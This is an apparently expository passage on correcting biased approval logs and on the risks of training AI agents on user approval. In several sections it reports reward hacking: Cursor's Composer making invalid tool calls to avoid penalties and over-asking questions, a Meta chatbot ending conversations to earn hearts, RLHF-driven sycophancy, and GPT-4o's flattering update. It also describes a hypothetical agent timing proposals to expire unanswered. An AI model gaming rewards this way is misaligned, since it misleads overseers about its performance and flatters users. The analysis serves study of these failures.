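An agent usually writes a new description for each proposal, and may recommend an action more warmly when it is more confident. Approval rates for warm and plain descriptions then differ partly because the actions differ. The agent's reasoning can also sway the user directly. Help Net Security's *AI vs. you* describes a study in which people often moved towards a model's judgement about a permission after reading its explanation, and sometimes supported an unsafe decision as a result. The participants' choices had no real consequences, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own data.

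To measure this effect, the builder can split each proposal into facts and an argument. Ordinary software fills in a fixed format with the facts, such as the action, its recipient, its cost and whether the user can reverse it. The agent writes the argument, which the assistant shows for a random half of proposals. The builder then asks users to judge a random sample from each half again, with all the facts but no argument.

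Suppose that, across many users, each half contains 1,000 proposals and the second judgements, scaled up, give the following results.

| | With the argument | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 900 | 800 |
| Approved and endorsed on second judgement | 760 | 740 |
| Approved but not endorsed | 140 | 60 |

The argument produced 100 more approvals, but users endorsed only 20 more of the approved actions and would have refused the other 80 on reflection. If users had endorsed 80 of the 100 instead, the argument would mostly have helped them recognise actions they wanted, and the builder would have good reason to keep showing it. Approval rates would have differed by ten points in both cases.

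## Correcting for actions the agent never proposed

An agent never proposes most of the actions it could take, so the log contains no user response to them. Recommender researchers call the resulting distortion exposure bias. An agent that proposes only what it expects the user to approve will log mostly approvals and collect almost no evidence about other actions.

Suppose the email and calendar assistant meets 1,000 situations in which it could act. In 800 easy ones, such as moving a clashing appointment, the user would endorse its action 90% of the time. In 200 hard ones, such as replying to a complaint, the user would endorse it 30% of the time. The assistant proposes an action in 90% of the easy situations and 10% of the hard ones. Suppose also that the user reads and answers every proposal.

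| | Situations | Proposals | Approvals | Weight | Approvals after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 720 | 648 | 1.11 | 720 |
| Hard | 200 | 20 | 6 | 10 | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 740 | 654 | | 780 |

The user approved 654 of the 740 proposals in the log, or 88%. That rate is correct for the proposals the assistant made, but it overstates how often the user would endorse the assistant's actions across all the situations it meets. Weighting recovers the true rate for all situations, which is 78%.

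If the assistant never makes a proposal in a hard situation, positivity fails and there are no decisions from hard situations to weight. The easy situations still contribute 720 endorsements, but the hard ones could add anywhere from none to 200, so the overall endorsement rate lies between 72% and 92%.

### Three estimators

The table uses inverse propensity weighting, with the probability of a proposal in place of the probability of an answer. Let s be the probability that the agent makes a proposal in a situation with recorded facts x, and let m be a model's prediction of the user's answer there. As before, S is 1 if the agent made the proposal and A is 1 if the user approves. Over N situations, the three standard estimators are

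inverse propensity: (1/N) × Σ (S × A / s)

self-normalised: Σ (S × A / s) / Σ (S / s)

doubly robust: (1/N) × Σ [m + (S / s) × (A − m)].

All three methods require s to be above zero in every relevant situation. They also require that, among situations with the same x, the agent's decision to propose is unrelated to whether the user would approve. The first two need correct propensities, and the third needs either correct propensities or correct predictions.

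The self-normalised estimator divides by the sum of the weights, which is itself an estimate of N, so it works even if nobody counted the situations in which the agent proposed nothing. It also ensures that the estimated approval and rejection rates add up to 100%. Suppose that by chance the assistant makes 30 hard proposals instead of 20 and the user approves nine. Plain weighting then gives an approval rate of 81% and a rejection rate of 29%, which add up to 110%, while the self-normalised rates are 74% and 26%.

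The builder could improve the estimate further by counting the hard situations. The assistant made proposals in 30 of the 200, so the builder could use the observed propensity of 0.15 instead of the intended 0.1. Nine approvals divided by 0.15 is 60, which brings the estimate back to exactly 78%. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) reports the same effect in experiments, where estimated propensities sometimes gave more accurate results than the true ones.

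The doubly robust estimator starts with the model's predictions for all N situations and uses the weighted answers to correct them. Better predictions need smaller corrections, as *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) explains for search ranking, which makes the estimate more stable. In the table below, the wrong prediction is that the user would endorse 80% of hard actions instead of 30%, and the wrong propensity for hard situations is 0.04 instead of 0.1. The correct answer is always 78%.

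| What is wrong | Predictions alone | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 88% | 78% | 78% |
| Propensities | 78% | 87% | 78% |
| Both | 88% | 87% | 63% |

In the last row, the model predicts that the user will approve 16 of the 20 hard proposals, but the user approves six. Each of the ten missing approvals counts 25 times, so the correction subtracts 250 from the predicted 880 approvals. The result is further from the truth than either of the simpler estimates.

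Testa, Chiaromonte and Roeder (*Rescuing double robustness*, 2025) call this problem double fragility and consider it the normal case, since all models are wrong to some degree. They repeated a well-known simulation in which the true average is 210. With both models wrong and 1,000 cases, the root-mean-square error was 1.7 for predictions alone, 11.1 for weighting alone and 77.6 for the doubly robust estimator. With 200 cases, the doubly robust error was only 21.9, so it grew with more data. The median error was much smaller, at 5.3, so a minority of extreme estimates caused most of the root-mean-square error.

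Their remedy limits the correction so that the estimate stays close to the two simpler ones, and it cut the error from 77.6 to 2.2. A simpler precaution is to calculate all three estimates and distrust a doubly robust result that falls well outside the range of the other two.

The doubly robust estimator can't make up for a failure of positivity. If the assistant never makes hard proposals, there are no user answers to correct the model's predictions for them, so that part of the estimate is just the model's prediction. The overall estimate would be 88% if the model predicts 80% for hard proposals and 78% if it predicts 30%.

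The requirement about recorded facts is harder to check than positivity. Suppose the assistant made its 20 hard proposals in the situations where it felt most confident, and the user would endorse only 15% of the actions in the other 180. Weighting still gives 78%, but the true rate is about 75%. If the log stored the assistant's confidence, the builder could adjust for it. Otherwise, the builder can test how much an error in the propensities would change the estimate. If the true propensity behind the six hard approvals could be anywhere from half to double the recorded one, the estimate ranges from 75% to 84%. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) applies this idea to training. It sets a limit on the error in the propensities and trains the model for the worst case within that limit.

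### Tests on randomly chosen songs and coats

To test whether a correction works, researchers need ratings of items the system would not normally have shown and users would not have picked. They usually collect these by asking people to rate items chosen at random.

Schnabel and colleagues began with a simulation. They used a model to fill the gaps in a collection of 100,000 film ratings, so that they knew every "true" rating. They then revealed 5% of the ratings, favouring high ones, and compared two sets of predictions. The first set wrongly gave five stars to some one-star films, and the second wrongly gave five stars to the same number of four-star films. The first set was worse, with an average error of 0.102 stars against 0.026. On the revealed ratings alone, however, its error appeared to be only 0.011, against 0.173 for the second. The revealed ratings included few one-star films,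 so most of the first set's mistakes were not counted. Weighted estimates matched the true errors almost exactly.

They then trained rating predictors on two real datasets and tested them on random items. The errors below are mean squared errors on a five-point scale.

| Data | Ratings for training | Ratings for testing | Error, unweighted | Error, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! R3 | Over 300,000, for songs that 15,400 users chose | Ten random songs for each of 5,400 users | 1.891 | 0.989 |
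| Coat | 24 coats that each of 290 online shoppers had looked at | 16 random coats for each shopper | 1.202 | 1.093 |

Weighting cut the error by 48% for songs but only 9% for coats. The songs and coats differ in many ways, but so did the method. For the coats, the researchers predicted propensities from recorded facts such as age and coat type. For the songs, they set aside 5% of the random ratings, about 2,700, and calculated

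P(rated | r stars) = P(r stars | rated) × P(rated) / P(r stars).

This propensity depends on the rating itself, so it can handle ratings that are missing not at random. However, estimating P(r stars) requires a random sample. The unweighted method had no such sample, so some of the gain on songs may come from the extra data. For an agent, the equivalent would be a small random set of situations in which it always makes a proposal, even if it expects the user to refuse.

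### Models that infer what the user saw

When a recommender records clicks but no dislikes, an exposure model treats whether the user saw each item as a hidden variable. The best-known example, ExpoMF, alternates between estimating what users like and what they saw (Liang, McInerney and colleagues, *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation*, 2015).

ExpoMF uses a bell curve for preferences, but a yes-or-no version is easier to follow. That version uses the same formula as expectation-maximisation does for an unapproved proposal in a digest, but replaces e₅ with μ, the prior chance that the user saw the item. With μ at 0.5, the chance that the user saw an unclicked song is 9% if the model estimates a 90% chance that they like it, and 44% if it estimates a 20% chance. The model uses these figures as weights, so the first song counts as 0.09 of a dislike and the second as 0.44. In Liang and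 colleagues' example, a Radiohead fan who hasn't played some Radiohead tracks probably doesn't know about them.

ExpoMF matched or beat a standard method on four datasets, covering music listening, clicks on scientific papers, saved references and visits to places. The results were very sensitive to μ, so the researchers estimated it from an item's popularity or from facts about the item, such as its location. A New Yorker, for example, is unlikely to have come across a restaurant in Las Vegas.

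An agent's builder has an advantage here, because the log records exactly what the agent proposed. The only unknown is whether the user examined each proposal. An exposure model could estimate this for proposals that expire, but it can also discount evidence that its estimates of the user's preferences are wrong. If it assigns a 90% probability to the user wanting a weekly expenses summary, and nothing revises that estimate, ten expired proposals for the summary count as less than one rejection in total.

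Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019), in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, object that ExpoMF gives the most weight to items that users probably saw, which are mostly popular ones, and so learns little about rare items. They instead weight clicks by inverse propensity, where the propensity θ is the chance that the user saw the item. A click counts as 1/θ likes and 1 − 1/θ dislikes, and a missing click counts as one dislike. With θ at 0.1, each click counts as ten likes and minus nine dislikes. Suppose users would like 60 of 100 such items. They see and click about six of those 60, which count as 60 likes. The 94 missing clicks add 94 dislikes and the six clicks subtract 54, which leaves the correct 40.

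Saito and colleagues tested this on the Yahoo! songs, counting ratings of four or five as "relevant". For the top five recommendations, their method scored 20.4% higher than ExpoMF on a measure of how well relevant songs rank. On the less popular half of the songs, it beat the best rival by 11.8%, although ExpoMF was better at picking a single top song from that half. They estimated θ from the number of clicks each song had received. A song can get many clicks because people like it, so the estimate partly mixes popularity with exposure.

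The choice of training method can matter more than the weights. Ren, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Unbiased Pairwise Learning from Implicit Feedback for Recommender Systems*, used the same songs but simulated the clicks differently. Saito and colleagues' method scored only 2.6% higher than one that gave every missing click the same reduced weight. An uncorrected method that learned from pairs of songs, one clicked and one not, did better than both. Adding Ren and colleagues' correction to this method raised its score by a further 6%.

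Another approach is to infer which missing answers would probably have been refusals. Rajpal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Before Sampling*, studied customer-support conversations in which a company offered some of its nine products. They found rules such as "customers with a low balance and small deposits rarely buy this" in the records of customers who had received an offer, then applied these rules to customers who had not. Among held-out customers whose answers were known, 94.9% of the predicted refusals were correct. This was only a 7.5% relative improvement over the comparison methods, which implies that about 88% of their predicted refusals were correct. The known answers came only from people the company had chosen to approach, so this test doesn't measure how well the rules work for everyone else. An agent's builder would have the same difficulty predicting which unproposed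 actions the user would reject.

### When correcting for exposure makes predictions worse

Correcting for exposure can make a learner worse at predicting what users do next. In *BPL*, Kang, Lian and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on Yahoo! R3, Coat and KuaiRec, a dataset that records how much of each item people watched. They used one test set of ordinary interactions and another unaffected by the recommender's choices. Methods that corrected for exposure did better on the unaffected set but considerably worse on the ordinary one. Their errors fell for items unlike those the user had rated and rose for items similar to them.

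This is because a large weight on a few unusual cases reduces the influence of the common ones. Kang and colleagues' own method learns from an uncorrected model when a case resembles the recorded ones, and from its own stable predictions otherwise. It had the best overall balance between the two tests.

Whether to correct an approval log for actions the agent never proposed depends on what the builder wants to predict. If the agent will keep making the same kinds of proposals, an uncorrected learner may well predict the user's answers better. If the builder wants the agent to handle complaints as well as appointments, errors on rare cases matter more and the correction is worth making. The correction still requires good propensities, and *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) describes setting them as a major unsolved challenge even in recommender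 research.

### Multiplying and limiting the weights

An action must pass several steps before the user answers it, and the propensities of those steps multiply. If the agent proposes an action with probability 0.1, and the user examines the proposal with probability 0.4 and then answers it with probability 0.5, the chance of an answer is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.02, so the answer gets a weight of 1/0.02 = 50.

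Each probability must be conditional on the previous step. In this example, the user examines 40% of the agent's proposals and answers half of those, so 20% of all proposals get an answer. A builder who takes the 20% from the log and also multiplies by 0.4 for examination will count that step twice and get a weight of 125.

Large weights make a long log much less informative than it looks. Suppose 700 answers count once each and ten count 50 times each. A common approximation for the equivalent number of equally weighted answers is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 1,200² / 25,700, or about 56, so the builder's 710 answers give roughly the precision of 56 equally weighted ones.

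The usual remedy is clipping, which replaces every propensity below a floor M with M. This introduces an error whose direction depends on the estimator. In the example with 1,000 situations, a floor of 0.2 makes each hard approval count five times instead of ten. The plain weighted estimate falls from 78% to 75% because it now leaves out half of the hard endorsements. The self-normalised estimate rises to 83% because the hard situations count for less.

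Whether clipping is worthwhile depends on the amount of data. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the plain weighted estimate, in percentage points.

| | 1,000 situations | 100 situations |
|---|---|---|
| No floor | 2.5 | 7.9 |
| Floor of 0.2 | 3.3 | 5.5 |

Clipping adds the same three-point bias here regardless of the log's length, but it removes much less random error in a long log than in a short one. Saito and colleagues tried floors between 0.01 and 0.1 and chose among them by testing on held-out data. A builder could choose the floor the same way and lower it as the log grows.

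An earlier method for learning from pairs of songs divides by the product of two propensities, which can make its weights very large, so it limits the large negative terms that result. Ren and colleagues removed this limit, which made the method unbiased in theory, but its score on the Yahoo! songs fell by about 3%, to the level of the uncorrected version.

Smoothing is a gentler alternative. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (2026) blends each individual propensity estimate with one for the whole collection, and this method did better than other corrections on six datasets. An assistant that has handled only three complaints could similarly blend its estimate for complaints with one based on all the emails it has handled.

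### Routine actions that leave the log

Agents have an exposure problem that recommenders mostly lack, because users can tell an agent to stop asking for approval. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad because they allowed programs such as Python, which can run almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had used the mode that bypasses permission checks or had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

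Automatic review removes even more questions. Since August 14, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have used auto mode unless the user or an administrator has set another mode. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. The remaining answers will therefore mostly concern doubtful work, as they do with Kiro's reviewer.

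A standing rule can make a satisfied user look dissatisfied. Suppose the user endorses 98% of actions in 400 of the 800 easy situations and 82% in the other 400, and sets a rule that always allows actions in the first group. The log now has 360 easy proposals with about 295 approvals, plus the same 20 hard proposals with six approvals. The approval rate falls from 88% to 79%, even though the user's preferences haven't changed and they trust the assistant enough to stop checking half of its easy work.

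The agent should record every action it takes under a rule that lets it act without asking, along with the rule and the date the rule began. These records should not count as approvals, because a user who allows Python commands because they are tired of questions about tests has not endorsed every Python script the agent might write. The actions happen anyway, so the agent can safely show the user a random sample afterwards and ask whether each was what they wanted. This sampling gives every such action a known chance of getting an answer without bringing back the questions the user wanted to avoid.

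### Results that exist only for approved actions

A builder who wants to predict outcomes also has no outcome data for rejected actions, because the agent carries out only the actions the user approves. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses the standard example, bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases them.

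*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem from work with a small-loans company. The company's records showed whether borrowers had repaid the loans its officers approved, and so what would have happened if a model had refused those loans, but not what would have happened if the model had approved loans the officers refused.

Suppose a builder wants to let the assistant act alone on 700 of its 740 proposals. The user approved 640 of the 700 and rejected 60, and 608 of the approved actions turned out well. If all 60 rejected actions would have gone badly, the success rate is 608/700, or 87%. If all 60 would have gone well, it is 668/700, or 95%.

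It is risky to assume that the 60 actions would have turned out like similar actions the user approved. D'Amour points out that people decide partly on "intangibles" that nobody records. For example, a user may refuse to pay a supplier because of something a colleague said at lunch.

Weighting may not be possible either. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that when people decide by predicting the outcome, a builder can't assume that every case had a real chance of producing a result. Consistent users are easier to predict, but they leave larger gaps in the record of results. For example, if a user always refuses to send contracts on a Friday, the log will contain no results for Friday contracts, however long it is.

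The builder can't close these gaps by carrying out rejected actions at random, but might narrow them by running a trial with two versions of the approval screen. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who showed that when a trial randomly assigns cases to two ways of making a decision, combining the results gives tighter bounds on the performance of a third, untested system than using either set alone. If a more detailed screen leads users to approve different actions, the agent will learn the results of some actions that users of the other screen would have rejected.

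### When each log shapes the next one

Like a recommender trained on its own log, an agent determines what goes into its next log by choosing what to propose. Over time, this lets it correct overestimates of the user's approval but not underestimates. Suppose the agent tries each new kind of action five times and drops it if the user approves fewer than three. If the user would approve a kind of action 60% of the time, the agent still has about a 32% chance of dropping it. The agent then collects no more answers about it and never discovers the mistake. A kind the user would approve only 40% of the time has the same 32% chance of being kept, but the agent continues to propose it, so later rejections can correct the error.

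In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that retraining on accepted cases alone can lead to the worst parameter value the model allows. In their example, all borrowers repay, and 10% of them have x = 1 while 90% have x = −1. The model predicts repayment with probability 1/(1 + exp(−θx)), where θ can range from 0 to some maximum B. If the lender had everyone's results, the best permitted θ would be 0, which gives both groups the same prediction. But a lender that starts with any positive θ and accepts only applicants with θx of at least 0 will lend only to the first group. All of them repay, so retraining pushes θ to B, where the model gives the second group the lowest repayment probability it can.

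The borrowers in this example don't change, but in practice people also adapt to the system. A user who finds that the assistant handles appointments well may start giving it harder ones, so the assistant's success could lower its approval rate.

Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy uses the real results for accepted cases and a cautious estimate for the rest. The builder sets a lowest and highest plausible chance of a good result, l and u, for each case, and trains the model to limit its loss in the worst case within that range. For a standard linear classifier, they show that after one round of retraining

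distance from the full-data model ≤ (R/γ) × average of (1 − O)(u − l).

Here O is 1 if the result is known, R is the largest size of a case's features, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves. If the assistant never makes hard proposals and has no information about them, the average is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. If outside evidence puts their endorsement rate between 10% and 50%, the average falls to 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. In simulated lending, the method performed nearly as well as retraining with every result. But the theory does not guarantee that repeated rounds settle on a stable model, and the quality of the method depends on the limits the builder sets.

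### Recording propensities and exploring safely

An agent's builder can avoid much of the work of estimating how likely the agent was to propose each action by controlling and recording how it chooses its proposals. Schnabel and colleagues distinguish cases in which users choose what to rate from cases in which the system chooses what to show. In the second case, the system's designers already know the propensities, meaning the probability that each item is shown.

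Propensity weighting works only if there is some randomness in which actions the assistant proposes. If the assistant proposes every action with a predicted approval rate above 70% and none below, each action's propensity (its probability of being proposed) is either 1 or 0, and weighting can't recover anything about the actions below that threshold.

A language model's randomness is a poor substitute for random selection with set probabilities. The model can describe the same action in many ways, so it is hard to calculate the probability that it would have suggested that action. A simpler method is to have the model list several candidates and let ordinary software pick one. With four candidates, the software might pick the model's top choice 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, so that no answer counts more than 20 times for this step. The log should store the whole list,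 the probabilities, the choice and the agent's version, as well as situations in which the agent chose to propose nothing. Actions that are never listed still have a propensity of zero.

Exploration should vary which harmless option the agent proposes, but never which action it carries out without asking. Many users approve without reading, so every option the agent might propose should be harmless even if the user approves it by reflex. The agent could offer to archive a newsletter or find a different time for a meeting, but not to pay an invoice or delete a folder. In response to a complaint, it could propose saving a draft instead of sending a reply. Approval would then show that the user wanted a draft, but it would be weaker evidence that they would want the agent to send a reply.

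For actions that are too risky to include, the assistant can ask a question without acting on the answer, such as "Would you want me to pay invoices like this one?" The answer is hypothetical, but it provides some evidence where the log has none. Without it, the builder has to rely on bounds.

Random proposals also take up the user's time. Kang and colleagues note that showing people random items inevitably makes them less satisfied, which is why few companies collect such data. In the main example, raising the share of hard situations that get a proposal from 10% to 20% would cut the root-mean-square error of the weighted estimate from 2.5 points to 1.8. The user would see 20 more proposals and reject about 14 of them. That seems acceptable over several months, but if the extra proposals all arrived in one week, the user might start to read everything less carefully, which would make the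 rest of the log less reliable.

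## Whether learning from approvals favours proposals that are easy to approve

Suppose the builder retrains the email and calendar assistant every week to get more approvals, and the approval rate among answered proposals rises from 86% to 95%. The assistant may have learned to propose what the user wants, but the rate could also rise this much if it proposed smaller actions, made proposals that the user reads less closely, described its proposals more persuasively, or stayed silent unless approval was nearly certain. Training that rewards only approval does not favour better proposals over ones that are just easier to approve.

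### How approval can rise without better proposals

In the simple model of reading, the approval rate is 1 − a(1 − g), where a is the share of proposals the user reads and g is the share they would endorse on reading. Two kinds of proposal can therefore have almost the same approval rate even if the user reads and endorses most of one kind but rarely reads the other.

| Proposal | Endorsed on reading (g) | Read (a) | Approved |
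|---|---|---|---|
| A short reply, shown in full | 90% | 90% | 91% |
| A bundle of calendar changes, shown as one line | 60% | 20% | 92% |

A learner that maximises approval would choose the bundles, although the user would refuse 40% of them on reading.

Approval rates also don't measure how much an action is worth. Suppose the user approves 98% of proposals to archive a newsletter, each of which saves four seconds, and 70% of drafted replies, each of which saves four minutes. Ranking by approval rate puts the newsletter proposals first, even though a hundred of them save about six and a half minutes and a hundred drafts save 280 minutes.

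How far a learner drifts depends on the gap in approval rates and the amount of training. In the simplest kind of training, the model repeatedly makes proposals and learns to imitate those the user approved. Each round multiplies the odds of one kind of proposal over another by the ratio of their approval rates. For newsletters and drafts, the ratio is 0.98/0.70, or 1.4. If the assistant starts with equal numbers of each, newsletters make up 58% of proposals after one round, 84% after five and 97% after ten. The odds of bundles over short replies grow by only 1.1% per round, but from an equal start, bundles would make up 75% of the two after 100 rounds.

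Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that score well with a reward model built from people's judgements. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that this training increases sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong, when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the original model's high-scoring answers. This can happen even if nobody deliberately rewards agreement and the model has no intention to please.

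### Proposing less often

The code editor Cursor has trained its Tab model on programmers' decisions to accept or reject its suggestions. The model predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how they deployed each new version and collected fresh training data from it within two hours.

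In their simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore benefits from making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The reward used in practice also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

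The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Assuming the number of opportunities stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the rate rose because the model made fewer unwanted suggestions. For example, if the old acceptance rate was 25%, 75 of every 100 old suggestions were unwanted, and the new model would show about 54 unwanted ones in the same situations.

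GitHub reports a similar pattern for Copilot's "next edit suggestions". In the table, GitHub's figures are taken to be relative changes from the previous release, and the last column is the product of the first two.

| Release in 2025 | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

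Judged by acceptance rate alone, November's release would look like the best of the three, but only April's led developers to accept more suggestions. May's release was still worthwhile, because developers had complained of too many suggestions and hid them 20% less often after it. Fewer unwanted questions from a personal assistant would also be an improvement, and might leave the user with more attention for the remaining ones.

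A learner can also propose too little. GitHub's first attempt at this model, trained on pull requests, often suggested nothing and did worse than a general language model. Whether this happens depends on whether the learner's reward is a rate or a total. Suppose there are 100 situations, and the user would approve an action 90% of the time in 40 of them and 50% of the time in the other 60. Proposing in all of them gives an approval rate of 66%, while proposing only in the 40 gives 90%, so a learner that maximises the rate would stop proposing in the other 60. Cursor's simplified reward totals 41 for proposing in all 100 and 26 for proposing only in the 40, so a learner that maximises it would keep proposing in all 100.

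In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024) evaluated a filter that hides suggestions people would probably reject, using records from 535 programmers working with Copilot. The programmers accepted 22.5% of suggestions in the test data. One setting hid 52.9% of suggestions, of which the programmers had rejected 91.3%. Out of 1,000 suggestions, the filter would hide 529, including 46 that programmers had accepted. The remaining 471 would include 179 accepted ones, a rate of 38%. The paper gives 45.6%, but its formula subtracts only about ten of the 46 lost acceptances. At 38%, the acceptance rate rises by more than two-thirds while the number of accepted suggestions falls by a fifth.

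Timing alone can have a large effect on approval rates. In *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025), programmers accepted 4.9% of suggestions that appeared without delay, 15.4% after a fixed delay and 18.6% when the delay adapted to their behaviour. The phases ran one after another and weren't randomised, so other changes may have contributed. Waiting for a pause in someone's typing is considerate and probably helps them judge a suggestion. But an agent could also raise its approval rate by learning to ask at the end of the day, when the user approves everything to clear the list.

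### Proposing smaller actions

Acceptance can also favour small suggestions over complete ones. A programmer is more likely to accept the first line of a solution than the whole of it, because less can be wrong with one line. Mozannar and colleagues tested whether a model trained to predict acceptance would learn this preference. They cut off known solutions to 164 programming problems at every possible point and had the model score each version, from a single token to the full solution.

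Every fragment was correct, so the most useful choice was the complete solution. When the model was given only the problem description, the fragments it ranked highest were spread evenly over all lengths. When it was also given the first lines of the solution, its top-ranked fragment lay within the first fifth of the solution for over 60 problems, and was a single token for at least 40. The researchers point out that the model was trained only on Copilot's own suggestions, which may have been short, so the preference for short fragments may not come entirely from which suggestions users accepted.

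GitHub's experience supports the concern. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, but realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how many characters programmers accept and then keep. A later model raised that measure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

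A builder who tracks only the acceptance rate can also miss a real gain. Windsurf, another code editor, reports that a new version of its model produced 54% more characters per prediction with no change in the acceptance rate, though more characters are only a rough sign of more value.

Mozannar and colleagues give a formula for when a suggestion is worth showing. In terms of an assistant's proposals, showing one saves time on average if

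p > (checking time + waiting time) / (time to do it by hand − time to correct an approved version).

Suppose a drafted reply takes 20 seconds to check and one minute to correct, while writing the reply by hand takes five minutes, and the user doesn't have to wait for the draft. The draft is worth proposing if its chance of approval is above 20/240, or about 8%. If archiving a newsletter takes four seconds by hand and checking a proposal to archive it takes three, the proposal is worth making only if its chance of approval is above 75%. At the approval rates in the earlier example, each proposed draft saves an average of 148 seconds after checking, and each proposal to archive a newsletter saves less than one second. A single threshold for both, such as 25%, would allow many pointless newsletter proposals and suppress some useful drafts.

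### Leaving failures out of the data

Cursor also trains Composer, its coding agent, on how people respond to its work. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write that they can release an improved version as often as every five hours. They also describe two behaviours that raised the reward without helping users.

The engineers originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of completing a task. A real attempt earns −0.4 on average, which is worse than the 0 it gets for an invalid call. The engineers fixed this by keeping invalid calls in the data as negative examples.

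In the second case, part of the reward came from the edits Composer made. It received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never penalized asking another one. Editing rates would have fallen steeply if the engineers hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward.

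A learner can avoid penalties in the same way if the builder drops expired proposals from the approval log. Suppose the assistant has a weak proposal that the user would approve 30% of the time. It earns −0.4 on average if sent at noon, but nothing if sent at three in the morning with a two-hour deadline, because it expires. A learner that can choose the hour or the deadline may therefore learn to send its worst proposals when nobody will answer. Whether an answer is missing would then depend on the quality of the proposal.

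Training on user responses also helped Cursor. In a randomised comparison, edits by an updated Composer 1.5 stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are modest, and the comparison doesn't show how much larger they would have been without the two faults.

### Training on "love" reactions

Users of Meta AI can react to a message with a heart, and do so for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these reactions. To test how far they could push a chatbot towards earning hearts, they used the model to train three versions. Each version gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, but the weight for predicted hearts varied.

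| Weight on love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The reactions come from a randomised test with about a million prompts per version. Hearts are rare, so the estimate of the smaller gain is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%, but the larger gain is well established. Both trained versions became more cheerful and scored lower on safety.

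Users often leave a heart when they say goodbye, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The most heavily trained version learned to end conversations unnecessarily, sometimes saying goodbye at every turn. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

Before the training, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of love reactions across ten earlier chatbots, none of which had been trained directly to get them. This is good evidence that the model could predict reactions, but it is no evidence that maximising its score was safe. An approval predictor could likewise be accurate on an agent's existing proposals and still lead the next version to make worse ones.

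However, users who gave more love reactions on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week, even after Han and colleagues adjusted for how much they had used the chatbot. This is a correlation, and people who already liked the product may have been more likely both to react and to return.

In later, more cautious work on Meta's social chatbots, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) concluded in *CharacterFlywheel* that models of user reactions were unsuitable for direct optimisation. Users seldom gave a thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but often gave one to the final answer, so the predictor scored long answers above clarifying questions. Composer, by contrast, drifted towards asking more questions. The direction in each case depended on how the reward treated a question, so a builder should check this before training an agent that can ask for details.

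*CharacterFlywheel* describes 15 versions of a model, one of which, version 12, was over-optimised. The main reward model, trained on paid annotators' preferences, rated version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal test conversations, the figure was only 43.7%. When Meta released version 12, a measure of how deeply users engaged fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning and aims for about 60%.

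### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so it is unclear from this account how much of the effect came from the ratings.

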